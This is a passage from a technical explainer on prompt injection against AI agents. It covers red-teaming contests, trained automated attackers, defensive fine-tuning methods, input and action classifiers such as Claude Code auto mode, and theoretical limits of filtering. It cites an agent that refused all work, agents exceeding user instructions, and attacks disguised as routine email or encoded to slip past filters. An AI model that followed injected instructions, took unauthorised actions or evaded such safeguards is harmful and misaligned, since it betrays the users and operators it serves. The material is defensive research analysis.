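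Pay for finding failures can be modest. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* describes a security engineer at the games company Blizzard. He began for fun, entered more than 1,000 Arena challenges in almost a year, and earned $10,000. If agents keep getting harder to break, developers may have to pay more to keep people like him interested.

What a bounty pays for also affects which failures people look for. If a company pays only for attacks that steal data, few people will try to make the mail assistant write a misleading summary. Private arenas keep their results confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many failures participants found or whether the developer fixed them before launch.

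### Training a model to attack

Developers have tried for years to automate the search for failures. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* explains that earlier automated attackers tended either to repeat known tactics or to produce new ones that didn't work. For Atlas, OpenAI trained an automated attacker with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat the choices that scored well.

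The attacker, a language model, writes a candidate injection, such as text for a web page or an email. A simulator runs the browser agent as if it had come across that text, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker reads the record, revises the text and runs the simulation again. After several rounds it settles on a final version, and training rewards it if that version succeeds.

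OpenAI gives three reasons for training its attacker with reinforcement learning. First, serious attacks can take tens or even hundreds of steps, and the attacker finds out only at the end whether it has succeeded, which reinforcement learning can handle. Second, the attacker improves whenever OpenAI builds it on a stronger model. Third, the method can use a great deal of computing power to search for attacks, and it resembles the way human attackers adapt, by trying things and repeating what works. Unlike outsiders, OpenAI's attacker can read the agent's private reasoning. This helps OpenAI find failures first, but it makes the attacker's success rate a poor estimate of what an outsider would achieve.

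Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe OpenAI's next version, which trains attacker and defender together. One round works as follows:

1. The training software picks a task, a defending model and a goal for the attacker, such as sending a secret key to an outside server.
2. It chooses one place that a real attacker could control, usually a single tool result or file.
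3. The attacker tests drafts on the defender and submits a final attack.
4. Automated checks reject the attack if it breaks the rules, for example by having the wrong format.
5. The defender continues its task with the attack in place, and both models learn from the outcome.

The exact rewards vary by scenario. In simplified form, let $V$, $S$ and $T$ each equal 1 or 0, depending on whether the attack was valid, whether it succeeded and whether the defender finished its original task. Then

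$$R_{\text{attacker}} = V S, \qquad R_{\text{defender}} = (1 - S)\,T.$$

The factor $V$ stops the attacker from winning by changing things no outsider could change, and $T$ stops the defender from winning by refusing to do anything. As each side improves, the other needs better moves to earn its reward. Wallace and colleagues train the attacker against many defenders at once so that it doesn't just learn one model's quirks.

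In OpenAI's own comparison, GPT-Red found working attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios on OpenAI's replica of the late-2025 competition, while human contestants did so in 13%. The conditions weren't equal. GPT-5.1 joined the competition only in its second wave, and the contestants divided their time among 13 models. GPT-Red also had software for testing and revising its attacks. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack without that software, and did better with it.

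A test on a live system is harder to dismiss than one in simulation. OpenAI let GPT-Red attack an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office, after GPT-Red had practised on a simulated copy. GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new product worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and new safeguards are now being tested.

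Few organisations could repeat this work, because GPT-Red used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs after pretraining. Smaller companies can buy automated testing instead. Gray Swan, for example, trains an attacker called Shade on data from its human contests.

Automated attackers can also find the same failure over and over. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports on an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then retrained one version of the model on each tool's attacks and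 attacked both versions in three new ways. At worst, the version trained on PISmith's attacks failed in 19 of 40 tasks, and the version trained on RL-Hammer's failed in 11.

Forty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers chose tasks on which the model was already weak, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups. They think at least part of the gap arose because a tool that finds a working trick keeps rewording it. Both tools had checks meant to force variety, but the checks compared wording, so RL-Hammer could pass its own by changing capital letters. The number of successful attacks is therefore a poor measure of how thorough a search was. To get more variety, the researchers give the attacker an extra reward for using a technique it hasn't used before.

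Failed attacks are also hard to interpret. Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which 6,000 injection attempts failed. If these had been independent attempts of equal strength, the success rate would be below about 0.05% with 95% confidence, because $(1 - 0.0005)^{6000} \approx 0.05$. But this bound doesn't apply to an attacker with a better method. Willison takes the result as a sign that training against injection has made attacks much harder, but he still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage.

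### Sorting the findings

A search can find thousands of successful attacks when the team has time to fix only a few of their causes. Suppose a tester reports that an email disguised as an invoice query made the mail assistant forward a contract to an outsider. An engineer first tries to reproduce the failure with the same model version, system prompt, tools and mailbox.

One failed repeat proves little, because a model can respond differently to the same text. If an attack works with probability $p$, the chance of seeing it work at least once in $n$ independent runs is

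$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If an attack works half the time, an engineer who tries it five times has a 97% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. If it works 5% of the time, the engineer needs 59 tries for a 95% chance.

The engineer next looks for the root cause by changing one thing at a time. They might rewrite the email in plain words, send it from another address or move the same text to a web page. If the plain version of the attack also succeeds, the wording isn't the cause, and blocking particular phrases won't help. The failure may also have a second cause outside the model. For example, the company may have required approval for outgoing mail except to addresses in the manager's contacts, which included the outsider's. OpenAI uses records of successful attacks to find weaknesses in monitoring and other safeguards as well as in the model.

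The engineer can then group findings that share a technique and a path. The 63 simulation attacks in the late-2025 competition would be grouped under one technique, with a separate entry for each harmful action they reached. Without this step, a team might count fifty rewordings as fifty problems and delay work on a rarer attack that needs a different fix.

The team ranks the groups by how much harm an attack does and by its reach, meaning how many users, tasks and models it affects and how easily an outsider can start it. A finding with a low success rate can still be serious. If the invoice email works 5% of the time and an attacker sends it to 100 users of the assistant, the chance that at least one contract leaks is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or over 99%, assuming the outcomes are independent. That finding should probably rank above one that works 90% of the time but needs a document on the company's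 shared drive and only makes a summary less accurate. An attack that also worked on a more robust model moves up the list, since it is likely to work elsewhere.

Finally, the engineer stores the failure as a regression test, which the team reruns whenever it changes the model, the prompt or a tool. The test contains the mailbox, the planted email, the manager's request and the tool call that must not happen. It should also check that the manager still gets her summary, or an assistant that refuses all work would pass. Because the file contains a working attack, the team restricts who can read it. The team also keeps some variants of the test out of any training data, so that it can check whether a model that passes later has just memorised the test.

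## Training the model to ignore injected instructions

Many of the failures that testers find happen because the model obeyed an instruction it read in an email or a web page. A developer can address this cause directly by fine-tuning the model, or training it further on examples where the input contains injected instructions and the correct answer ignores them. Fine-tuning makes attacks less likely to succeed on every path through the system, and it doesn't slow the model down.

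### Ranking instructions by source

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) introduced OpenAI's ranking of message roles, which puts tool output last. They compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges.

To teach the ranking, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of examples. The first kind contained lower-ranked instructions that the model should follow. The researchers had a language model write a request, such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish", and split it into pieces. They put the pieces at different ranks and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. The second kind contained lower-ranked instructions that contradicted the higher-ranked ones or had nothing to do with them. For these, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked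 instructions.

For tasks like summarising, the researchers generated the training answers by using a system message to tell the model to treat any instructions in the text as data. They threw out the answers in which the injection still worked, then trained the model on the rest without the system message, so that it would treat such instructions as data by default.

Training improved robustness by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack excluded from training, including injections through tools other than the browser. Describing the hierarchy in the system prompt without training worked much less well. Wallace and colleagues still expected powerful attacks to succeed.

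### Reserved delimiters

A ranking doesn't help if an attacker can forge the labels. Brian Mastenbrook's 2022 attack, which supplied a fake finished translation and then a new instruction, is an early example of what researchers now call a completion attack. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) designed a defence with this attack in mind, shortly before OpenAI published its hierarchy.

StruQ first uses ordinary code to put the instruction and the data in separate fields, marked by reserved tokens. The code deletes any copies of these tokens from the data. It repeats this until none remain, because an attacker could nest one copy inside another so that deleting the inner one completes the outer one.

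The model then learns to follow only the instruction field. About half of its training examples are ordinary, a quarter have an unrelated instruction added to the data, and a quarter have a completion attack with made-up delimiters. In every example, the correct answer is a response to the original instruction.

Chen and colleagues tested StruQ on two models with 7 billion parameters, mostly by trying to make them print "Hacked!" in 208 test cases. A completion attack using the real delimiters worked in 96% of cases on the undefended models and in none with StruQ. With StruQ, no handwritten attack worked in more than 2% of cases. The defense had little effect on answer quality. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a reference model's, the Llama model's score did not fall and the Mistral model's fell by about one point.

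Optimised attacks were much more successful. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses a model's gradients to search for a string of characters that makes the model comply, still worked in 58% of cases on Llama and 56% on Mistral. StruQ's code can guarantee that an attacker never uses the real markers, but not that the model ignores instructions placed between them.

Training a model to trust certain labels also makes labelling mistakes more serious. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that correct labelling becomes a security requirement, because the model gives text under a privileged label more influence. For example, if the mail assistant's software copied a sender's display name into the system prompt, any stranger could give the model instructions with the highest rank.

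### One training pair from the mail assistant

StruQ trains the model only on correct answers. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argue in *SecAlign* that this leaves the attacker's answer too likely. When a program sorts pictures into a few categories, raising the probability of the right category lowers the others. But a language model with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens can write $V^L$ different answers of length $L$, so making one of them more likely may barely affect the one the attacker wants.

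SecAlign therefore shows the model a good and a bad answer to the same input. This is preference optimisation, which developers already use to train models on people's choices between answers. For the mail assistant, one example could look like this:

- The input $x$ is the finance manager's request to summarise her unread mail, together with the mail itself. One email, from a supplier, says that the March invoice is due on the 30th. It ends with an instruction to forward the latest contract to an outside address.
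- The preferred answer $y_w$ is a summary saying that the supplier's March invoice is due on the 30th.
- The rejected answer $y_l$ is a tool call that forwards the contract.

SecAlign builds such examples automatically. It takes an ordinary example and pastes in an instruction from a second example. The first example's correct answer becomes the preferred response, and the second's becomes the rejected one. The pasted instructions can be harmless, such as a question about whether dinosaurs exist, because the model should learn to ignore instructions in the wrong place whatever they ask for.

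Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to input $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ the same probability for a frozen copy from before training. The difference of their logarithms, $g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, measures how much more likely training has made an answer. SecAlign uses a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

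$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1 + e^{-\beta\,(g(y_w) - g(y_l))}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is a constant, set to 0.1. The loss rewards the model for making the summary more likely than it was before training, and for making the forwarding call less likely.

At the start, $g$ is 0 for both answers, so the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Suppose training makes the summary twice as likely and the forwarding call a million times less likely. Then $\beta\,(g(y_w) - g(y_l))$ becomes $0.1 \times (0.69 + 13.8) \approx 1.45$, and the loss falls to about 0.21. Almost all of that drop comes from making the forwarding call less likely. StruQ's loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, would have reflected only the doubling.

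In tests on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the most successful optimised attack worked in 89% and 97% of cases with no defence, 27% and 45% with StruQ, and 1% and 8% with SecAlign. The SecAlign models had trained on only two simple kinds of handwritten injection, so their resistance clearly extended beyond the attacks used in training. SecAlign also caused no measurable loss on AlpacaEval2, a later version of the same benchmark.

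### A shortcut that broke agents

AlpacaEval2 tests single answers to general questions, but most of the risk from injection lies with agents. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied SecAlign to a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, and tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks for agents that use tools.

| Version of Llama-3.3-70B | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success rate per test case |
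|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 59.8% | 14.7% |
| SecAlign | 6.2% | 0% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 84.5% | 1.9% |

SecAlign stopped every attack, but largely because the agent had stopped working. In one task, a model trained in a similar way returned an empty answer when the user asked it to read a file of notices from a landlord and adjust the rent payment. The agent failed because SecAlign's training examples always put the injection at the end of the data, so the model could succeed in training by ignoring the last instruction. In an agent's context, the last instruction is often the user's request.

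Meta-SecAlign corrects this by placing about half the injections at the beginning of the data. With everything else equal, that change raised the share of completed tasks from 15.5% to 84.5%. SecAlign had also taken its training answers from a dataset written by an older model, so training pulled the new model towards the older one's style as well. Meta-SecAlign instead has the undefended model write both answers, one to the clean input and one to the injected instruction alone. Answers from GPT-5, a stronger model, gave worse results on AgentDojo, probably because they were further from Llama's usual output.

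The improvement over the undefended model is specific to this version of Llama, which often got stuck in loops or failed to produce a usable tool call. Qwen3.6-27B probably gives a fairer picture of how much the training reduces task completion. On that model, the same training lowered completed tasks slightly, from 89.7% to 87.6%, and reduced the attack success rate per test case from 26.7% to 2.2%.

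Robustness against optimised attacks was much weaker, and Chen and colleagues write that prompt injection is not solved. GCG still worked in 47.1% of test cases on the 70-billion-parameter model, and later attackers did even better.

### Retraining Gemini on successful attacks

SecAlign's injections are quick to make because they don't depend on the model. Its developers ruled out training on GCG attacks, which take over half an hour each to generate. Google DeepMind put more effort into its attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes how the company trained Gemini 2.5 on injections that had succeeded in its own automated tests.

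The team first generated conversations with a wide range of tools, histories and invented private data, such as passport numbers. They then used three attack methods to search for injections that would make the model send the data out. TAP and Actor-Critic write injections in ordinary language, while Beam Search produces strings of random-looking tokens. The successful attacks seeded a generator that made thousands more.

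To get correct answers for training, the team added a warning to the prompt and ran the model again. They kept the answers in which the attack failed, then used a separate check to remove any that still seemed to follow the injection. They trained Gemini on these examples both directly and through reinforcement learning.

The table shows the share of held-out conversations in which each method's best injection worked. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

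| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Attack success fell by about 47 percentage points on average, but unevenly, and TAP still nearly always worked on the calendar tool. The two Gemini models also differ in more than this training. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability made the attacks in ordinary language harder to suppress.

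Before running new attacks, Shi and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing injections optimised against Gemini 2.0. The attacks' success rate per prompt fell from 92% to 18%. Without the new attacks, they say, they would have wrongly concluded that the model was much more robust than it is. The new attacks came from the same three methods that had supplied the training data, so the researchers claim protection only against known attacks and call any protection against others "unquantifiable".

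Google reports no noticeable loss of ability and added the data to Gemini's regular training. Its main public evidence is that Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other top models on a leaderboard based on user preferences. That shows the finished model was competitive, but not how it would have scored without the added data.

### Hierarchy training in 2026

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's newer training set, addresses the problem of stale attacks by generating new ones during training. Each task has a high-ranked instruction, such as a rule against revealing a PIN, and an empty slot for a lower-ranked message. An attacking model fills the slot by drafting a message, trying it on the current version of the model in training, and revising it within a fixed budget. As the model in training improves, the attacker has to find messages that are harder to resist.

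A short Python program then checks whether the answer obeyed the rule. Guo and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because the model in training might learn to fool it. They also kept the tasks easy, so that a failure would mean the model had followed the wrong instruction, not that it couldn't do the task.

The training raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. In a separate test, 127 paid attackers who could refine their attempts broke 36.2% of tasks on the original model and 11.7% on the trained one. Their success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%. The trained model also resisted every attack in OpenAI's fixed set of agent injections. But when the team trained an attacker against the finished model, the attacker's success rate rose steadily.

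Scores on science and mathematics didn't fall, but the model's win rate in chat against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 0.71 to 0.66, and a measure of users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Guo and colleagues call these regressions slight, though they might matter to a company selling a chat product.

The hierarchy that the training teaches also leaves a gap for agents. Guo and colleagues define it by starting with the set $\mathcal{B}_0$ of all possible responses and going down the ranks. If $\mathcal{C}_i$ is the set of responses that the $i$-th role accepts, then

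$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if this set is not empty,} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The model thus ignores a lower-priority instruction only if it can't follow both that instruction and the higher-priority ones. Read literally, this definition allows the instruction in the supplier's email, because the assistant can summarise the mail and also forward the contract. The 2024 version avoided this problem by having the model ignore unrelated instructions. Under the newer definition, the operator would need a system message that forbids acting on instructions in emails.

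Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* that the training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA also lack conflicts between two tasks, though they include conflicts between two rules and between a rule and a task. The team built 9,544 examples of conflicting tasks. In one, the system message says to wrap the user's message in tags, while the user's message says to swap the upper and lower case of the system message. Code computes both outputs, and DPO trains the model to prefer the one that follows the system message.

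Training on these puzzles helped with realistic tasks, even though the puzzles look nothing like office work. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B tried to run an installation command that it found in a software project's README file. After training, it summarised the project and asked before running the command. Chen and colleagues divided each model's performance under conflict by its performance without conflict. This ratio rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B, while average scores on ordinary tasks rose by 1.7 points for Qwen and fell by 1.1 for Gemma. The researchers didn't test attackers who adapt to the trained models.

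Other work changes how the model learns from each example. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five ranks of instructions and a loss that accounts for how severe a violation is. In *SecOPD* (2026), the model being trained writes its own answer to an input containing an injection, and learns from a teacher that sees only the clean version. This training cut the success rate of PISmith, one of the attack tools in the Waterloo experiment, to 9.0% on Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign. Ordinary performance stayed within a few points of the undefended model's.

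### Legitimate instructions in documents

In the task with the landlord's notices, the user wants the agent to act on what a notice says, so an agent that ignores everything in the file would be useless. But if it acts on every notice, it could send the rent to a thief.

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues recognised in 2024 that a model could prevent injections by never following lower-ranked instructions, but that this would make it much less useful. They still trained their model never to follow instructions in web pages and tool results, and left refinements for later. Meta-SecAlign also assumes that the software already separates trusted text from untrusted text, and offers no protection when the agent has to do this itself.

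Training can also make a model refuse harmless requests that resemble attacks. The 2024 model got worse on two tests built from such requests. Guo and colleagues added training examples to prevent this, such as a system message that gives a password and says it isn't confidential. When they left these examples out, average robustness rose slightly, from 0.941 to 0.957, but the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 0.950 to 0.831, and helpfulness on safety-related requests fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

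A model can still use the content of an instruction it doesn't follow. When Chen and colleagues asked models to rephrase commands without carrying them out, the undefended Llama-3.3-70B did so correctly 19.8% of the time and Meta-SecAlign 78.9%. A mail assistant needs this ability to report a supplier's request for a contract without sending the contract.

### Adding a new attack to the training data

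Suppose testers discover that a fake invoice query makes the mail assistant forward contracts. Training on that email alone would teach the model little about other attacks. The developer can instead use it as a seed, as Google did, to generate versions with other wording, tools and harmful actions. The developer can get the target answers by running the model on the same mailbox without the injection. The new data should also include real invoice queries that the assistant should handle, or the assistant may learn to avoid invoices. Guo and colleagues mixed in general tasks such as writing and tool use to protect the model's other abilities.

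Waiting for testers to supply seeds is slow. According to *PIPETTE* (2026), companies and researchers now commonly run an automated attacker against the model and retrain on the attacks that succeed. Anthropic exposes Claude to injections in simulated web pages during reinforcement learning and rewards it for refusing to comply. *SecPO* (2026) generates attacks inside the training loop. For each example, one model proposes several injections, a second judges how well each works on the current version of the model being trained, and training uses the best. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors for an 8-billion-parameter model, and *SecPO* released the resulting attacks so that others don't have to generate their own. OpenAI's GPT-Red also trains the attacker.

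After retraining, the developer reruns the stored regression tests, but Gemini's 18% shows that these aren't enough. The developer also has to search for new attacks on the retrained model, and the ones that work become starting points for the next round. A company that rents its model usually can't do any of this itself. If it finds the invoice attack, it needs another way to protect its contracts until the developer releases a new version.

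## Filtering inputs and blocking actions

A company that can't retrain its model can still put filters around it. A filter is separate from the model and can block text before the model reads it or actions the model tries to take. The company could add safeguards at several points as its mail assistant handles a supplier's email. Software can mark the email as untrusted before adding it to the prompt, a classifier can scan it for injected instructions, and another classifier can check any tool call the model makes after reading it.

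### Marking untrusted text

Marking changes the text so that the model can more easily treat it as data, but it doesn't block anything. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes several ways to do this. In delimiting, the system prompt tells the model that a document lies between the symbols << and >> and that it should never obey instructions between them. An attacker who guesses the symbols can write a fake closing marker. Datamarking instead repeats a special token throughout the document, and the system prompt warns the model about it. A fake closing marker then helps the attacker less, because the text after it still carries the token.

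At Google DeepMind, Shi and colleagues applied this idea to email by inserting a marker after every eight characters of the sender, subject and body. With a vertical bar as the marker, part of an injection might read `forward |the late|st contr|act`. They found that the method works mainly by breaking up the phrases that trigger the model, and that it mostly preserves the quality of summaries. The protection therefore depends on how the model splits text into tokens, and they expect it to work poorly against attacks in some languages. Microsoft uses spotlighting alongside a classifier called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

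### Scanning what the model reads

A classifier typically scores how likely a text is to contain an injection, and the software flags any text that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms.

How much a classifier helps varies widely. Anthropic scans all untrusted content that enters Claude's context in its Chrome extension, and it tested two generations of these safeguards with an automated attacker. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attacks succeeded with no safeguards. The original safeguards reduced that only to 7.6%, while the improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. Anthropic had improved both the classifiers and the way the system steers the model after an alarm, and the figures don't separate their effects.

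Anthropic also uses probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. In Claude Code, its programming agent, a probe that detects a likely injection leaves the text in place and adds a warning to treat it as suspect and return to the user's request. Alpay and Alpay would class this as annotation, because the model still reads the injection and could still follow it.

### Auto mode

Claude Code can ask its user to approve each risky command, but users approve nearly all of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an alternative that pairs the probes with a classifier on outgoing tool calls. The classifier takes over the user's job of approving actions:

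1. Ordinary code allows actions with little potential for harm, such as reading files or editing files inside the project.
2. Other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a language model that answers yes or no to blocking them. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking.
3. If the answer is yes, the model examines the same action again, this time reasoning in writing before it decides.
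4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software removes the tool results, which keeps injected text away from the classifier. It also removes the agent's own explanations, so a persuasive argument for a bad action can't sway the decision. On the mail assistant, this classifier would receive the manager's request for a summary and a call that sends a contract to an outsider. It could block the call based on those two inputs, without the supplier's email.

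With this design, the classifier can't check where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it invented. Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the tool results, but the classifier then did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users had authorised. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly requested.

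### What the safeguards stopped

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes tests of the previous model, Claude Opus 4.8, with and without safeguards. The table shows the results with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting. A scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeded.

| Test of Opus 4.8 | Safeguard | Successful attempts, without and with | Broken scenarios, without and with |
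|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Auto mode | 31.5%, 0.08% | 81 of 129, 1 of 129 |
| Coding | Probes only | 7.03%, 2.09% | 23 of 40, 15 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | Probes only | 7.14%, 5.11% | 7 of 14, 8 of 14 |

In the browser test, attackers had ten attempts per scenario, so 0.08% is one success in 1,290 attempts. This is the best evidence in the table that a filter can stop most attacks. But it comes from Anthropic, which sells the product and doesn't say whether the attackers could refine their attacks against auto mode itself.

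The probes did much less on their own. In the coding test, they cut successful attempts by about 70%, but an attacker with 200 attempts per scenario still broke 15 of the 40 scenarios. When the agent worked through the screen, they cut successful attempts by just over a quarter and did not reduce the number of broken scenarios. The tests used different attackers and tasks, so the gap between the first row and the others is not an exact measure of how much the action classifier contributed.

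Anthropic also reports error rates for auto mode's action classifier. On 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the quick first check wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second look reduced this to 0.4%. But the second look also raised the share of dangerous actions that the classifier missed, from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, and from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. With so few real cases, the true value of the 17% figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

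In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a project) hasn't agreed to a forced push, which can overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier has improved since then. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, attacked the classifier for two weeks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Apollo had held back, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, so the fix seems to extend beyond the examples Anthropic worked from. In a separate study, auto mode blocked 89%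 of planted dangerous commands, while human testers blocked 13.6%.

Anthropic also commissioned a test in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode. This is weak evidence that auto mode helps, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded, on average, against Anthropic's latest models without it. The researcher Johann Rehberger soon published an attack that got past auto mode on Opus 5 (Willison, 2026). Crosley notes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the commissioned test didn't include this attack, and that the attack's success rate of 60% to 80% is based on only five runs per version.

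### False alarms and shared misses

A filter with a low error rate can still produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose the company scans a million documents, ten of them malicious, with a filter that detects 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless documents. It will flag about ten attacks and about 5,000 harmless documents. If $\pi$ is the share of documents that are malicious, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

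$$\frac{d\pi}{d\pi + f(1-\pi)} = \frac{0.99 \times 0.00001}{0.99 \times 0.00001 + 0.005 \times 0.99999} \approx 0.2\%.$$

An employee who checks the alarms would have to read about 500 harmless documents for every attack. Finding more attacks would barely change this, since the filter already finds nearly all of them. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 harmless documents.

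The company therefore has to decide what an alarm should do. If the filter deletes whatever it flags, it removes about 5,000 genuine documents. A false alarm does much less harm if the filter only adds a warning, as Anthropic's probes do. The action classifier blocks actions, but the agent usually needs only one retry after a wrong block. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes 200 harmless actions has about a 55% chance of at least one wrong block, if the errors are independent. Long tasks would rarely finish if every block ended the session.

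A second filter helps only by catching attacks that the first one misses. If two filters each miss 5% of attacks and their errors are independent, $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.25\%$ of attacks get past both. But if half of the attacks that get past the first filter also get past the second, the share that gets past both is $0.05 \times 0.5 = 2.5\%$, ten times as many. Two classifiers that both read the supplier's email and were trained on the same attacks will probably share many of their errors.

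Anthropic tries to make its two layers fail independently by giving them different information. The probe inspects the tool result, which the action classifier never receives. The layers could still fail together if an injection looks like routine work and the requested action seems to fit the user's task.

### Attacks that look like ordinary mail

The email about restructuring materials, which worked on ChatGPT in half of OpenAI's tests, was written this way. It refers to a meeting last Thursday and lists action items. Two of them, sending role descriptions to HR and checking budgets with the finance team, are normal office tasks. The harmful request appears alongside them, with a claim that the assistant has "full authorization" to retrieve employee profiles. The email doesn't include a phrase like "ignore your earlier instructions," which a classifier could easily learn to flag.

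OpenAI says that "AI firewalls", which classify text before it reaches an agent, don't usually catch such developed attacks. Detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, and the filter often lacks the necessary context. In this case, it would need to check whether the user had really asked about those materials and whether the company had a compliance system at the address given, and the email doesn't contain either answer. A stricter threshold would also catch genuine mail from HR, which makes similar requests.

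An action classifier has a better chance, because it can check where the data would go. Auto mode's default rules block sending data to a service the user never specified, although Anthropic wrote them for programming. But the user's request for research on a new employee process could make this check harder, since looking up an employee's details would seem reasonable.

A filter also has to act before the harm occurs. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how the security company Salt Labs tested Manus, an AI agent that had access to a Gmail account. Manus recognised the researchers' first hidden instruction as malicious and warned the user. The researchers then tried disguising their text and eventually used a rare way of writing JavaScript with only a few distinct characters. Manus ran this code on a server, apparently just to decode the text for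 display, and warned the user only afterwards.

The researchers' code was harmless, and the flaw has since been fixed. A better classifier on the email might have detected the encoding, but another attacker could use a different one. A check on actions would have needed to detect that decoding this email meant running a stranger's code. Salt Labs concludes that guardrails on prompts and model behaviour are necessary but not sufficient, and that security has to cover what the agent does.

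### What a weaker filter cannot catch

The Manus attack worked because the agent could decode input that the filter could not recognise. Theorists have studied whether an attacker can always find such input.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, consider filters that judge the meaning of a text. They begin with Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour is acceptable. A filter therefore can't reliably judge every program that a model might read or write. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but virus detection shows how hard the problem is in practice.

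Their other argument does apply to texts of limited length. Suppose a user can ask the model to scramble its answer with any reversible rule that the user knows how to undo. For any forbidden text $y$ and any innocent-looking text $x$, some reversible rule turns $y$ into $x$, so the filter can't distinguish an ordinary answer $x$ from a disguised copy of $y$. If the filter must block every disguised copy, it has to block every text. Otherwise, it has to allow every text.

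This assumes that the model can apply any such rule accurately. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of shifting each letter of "all animals are equal" three places along the alphabet. Models make mistakes when they apply such rules unaided, but a model that can run programs in a code interpreter may not. In practice, scrambled text often looks like gibberish, so an operator could block anything unreadable.

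Blocking gibberish would not stop the attack that Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, construct, because its prompts look ordinary. It relies on a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to solve. One such puzzle is to compute

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n, \qquad n = pq,$$

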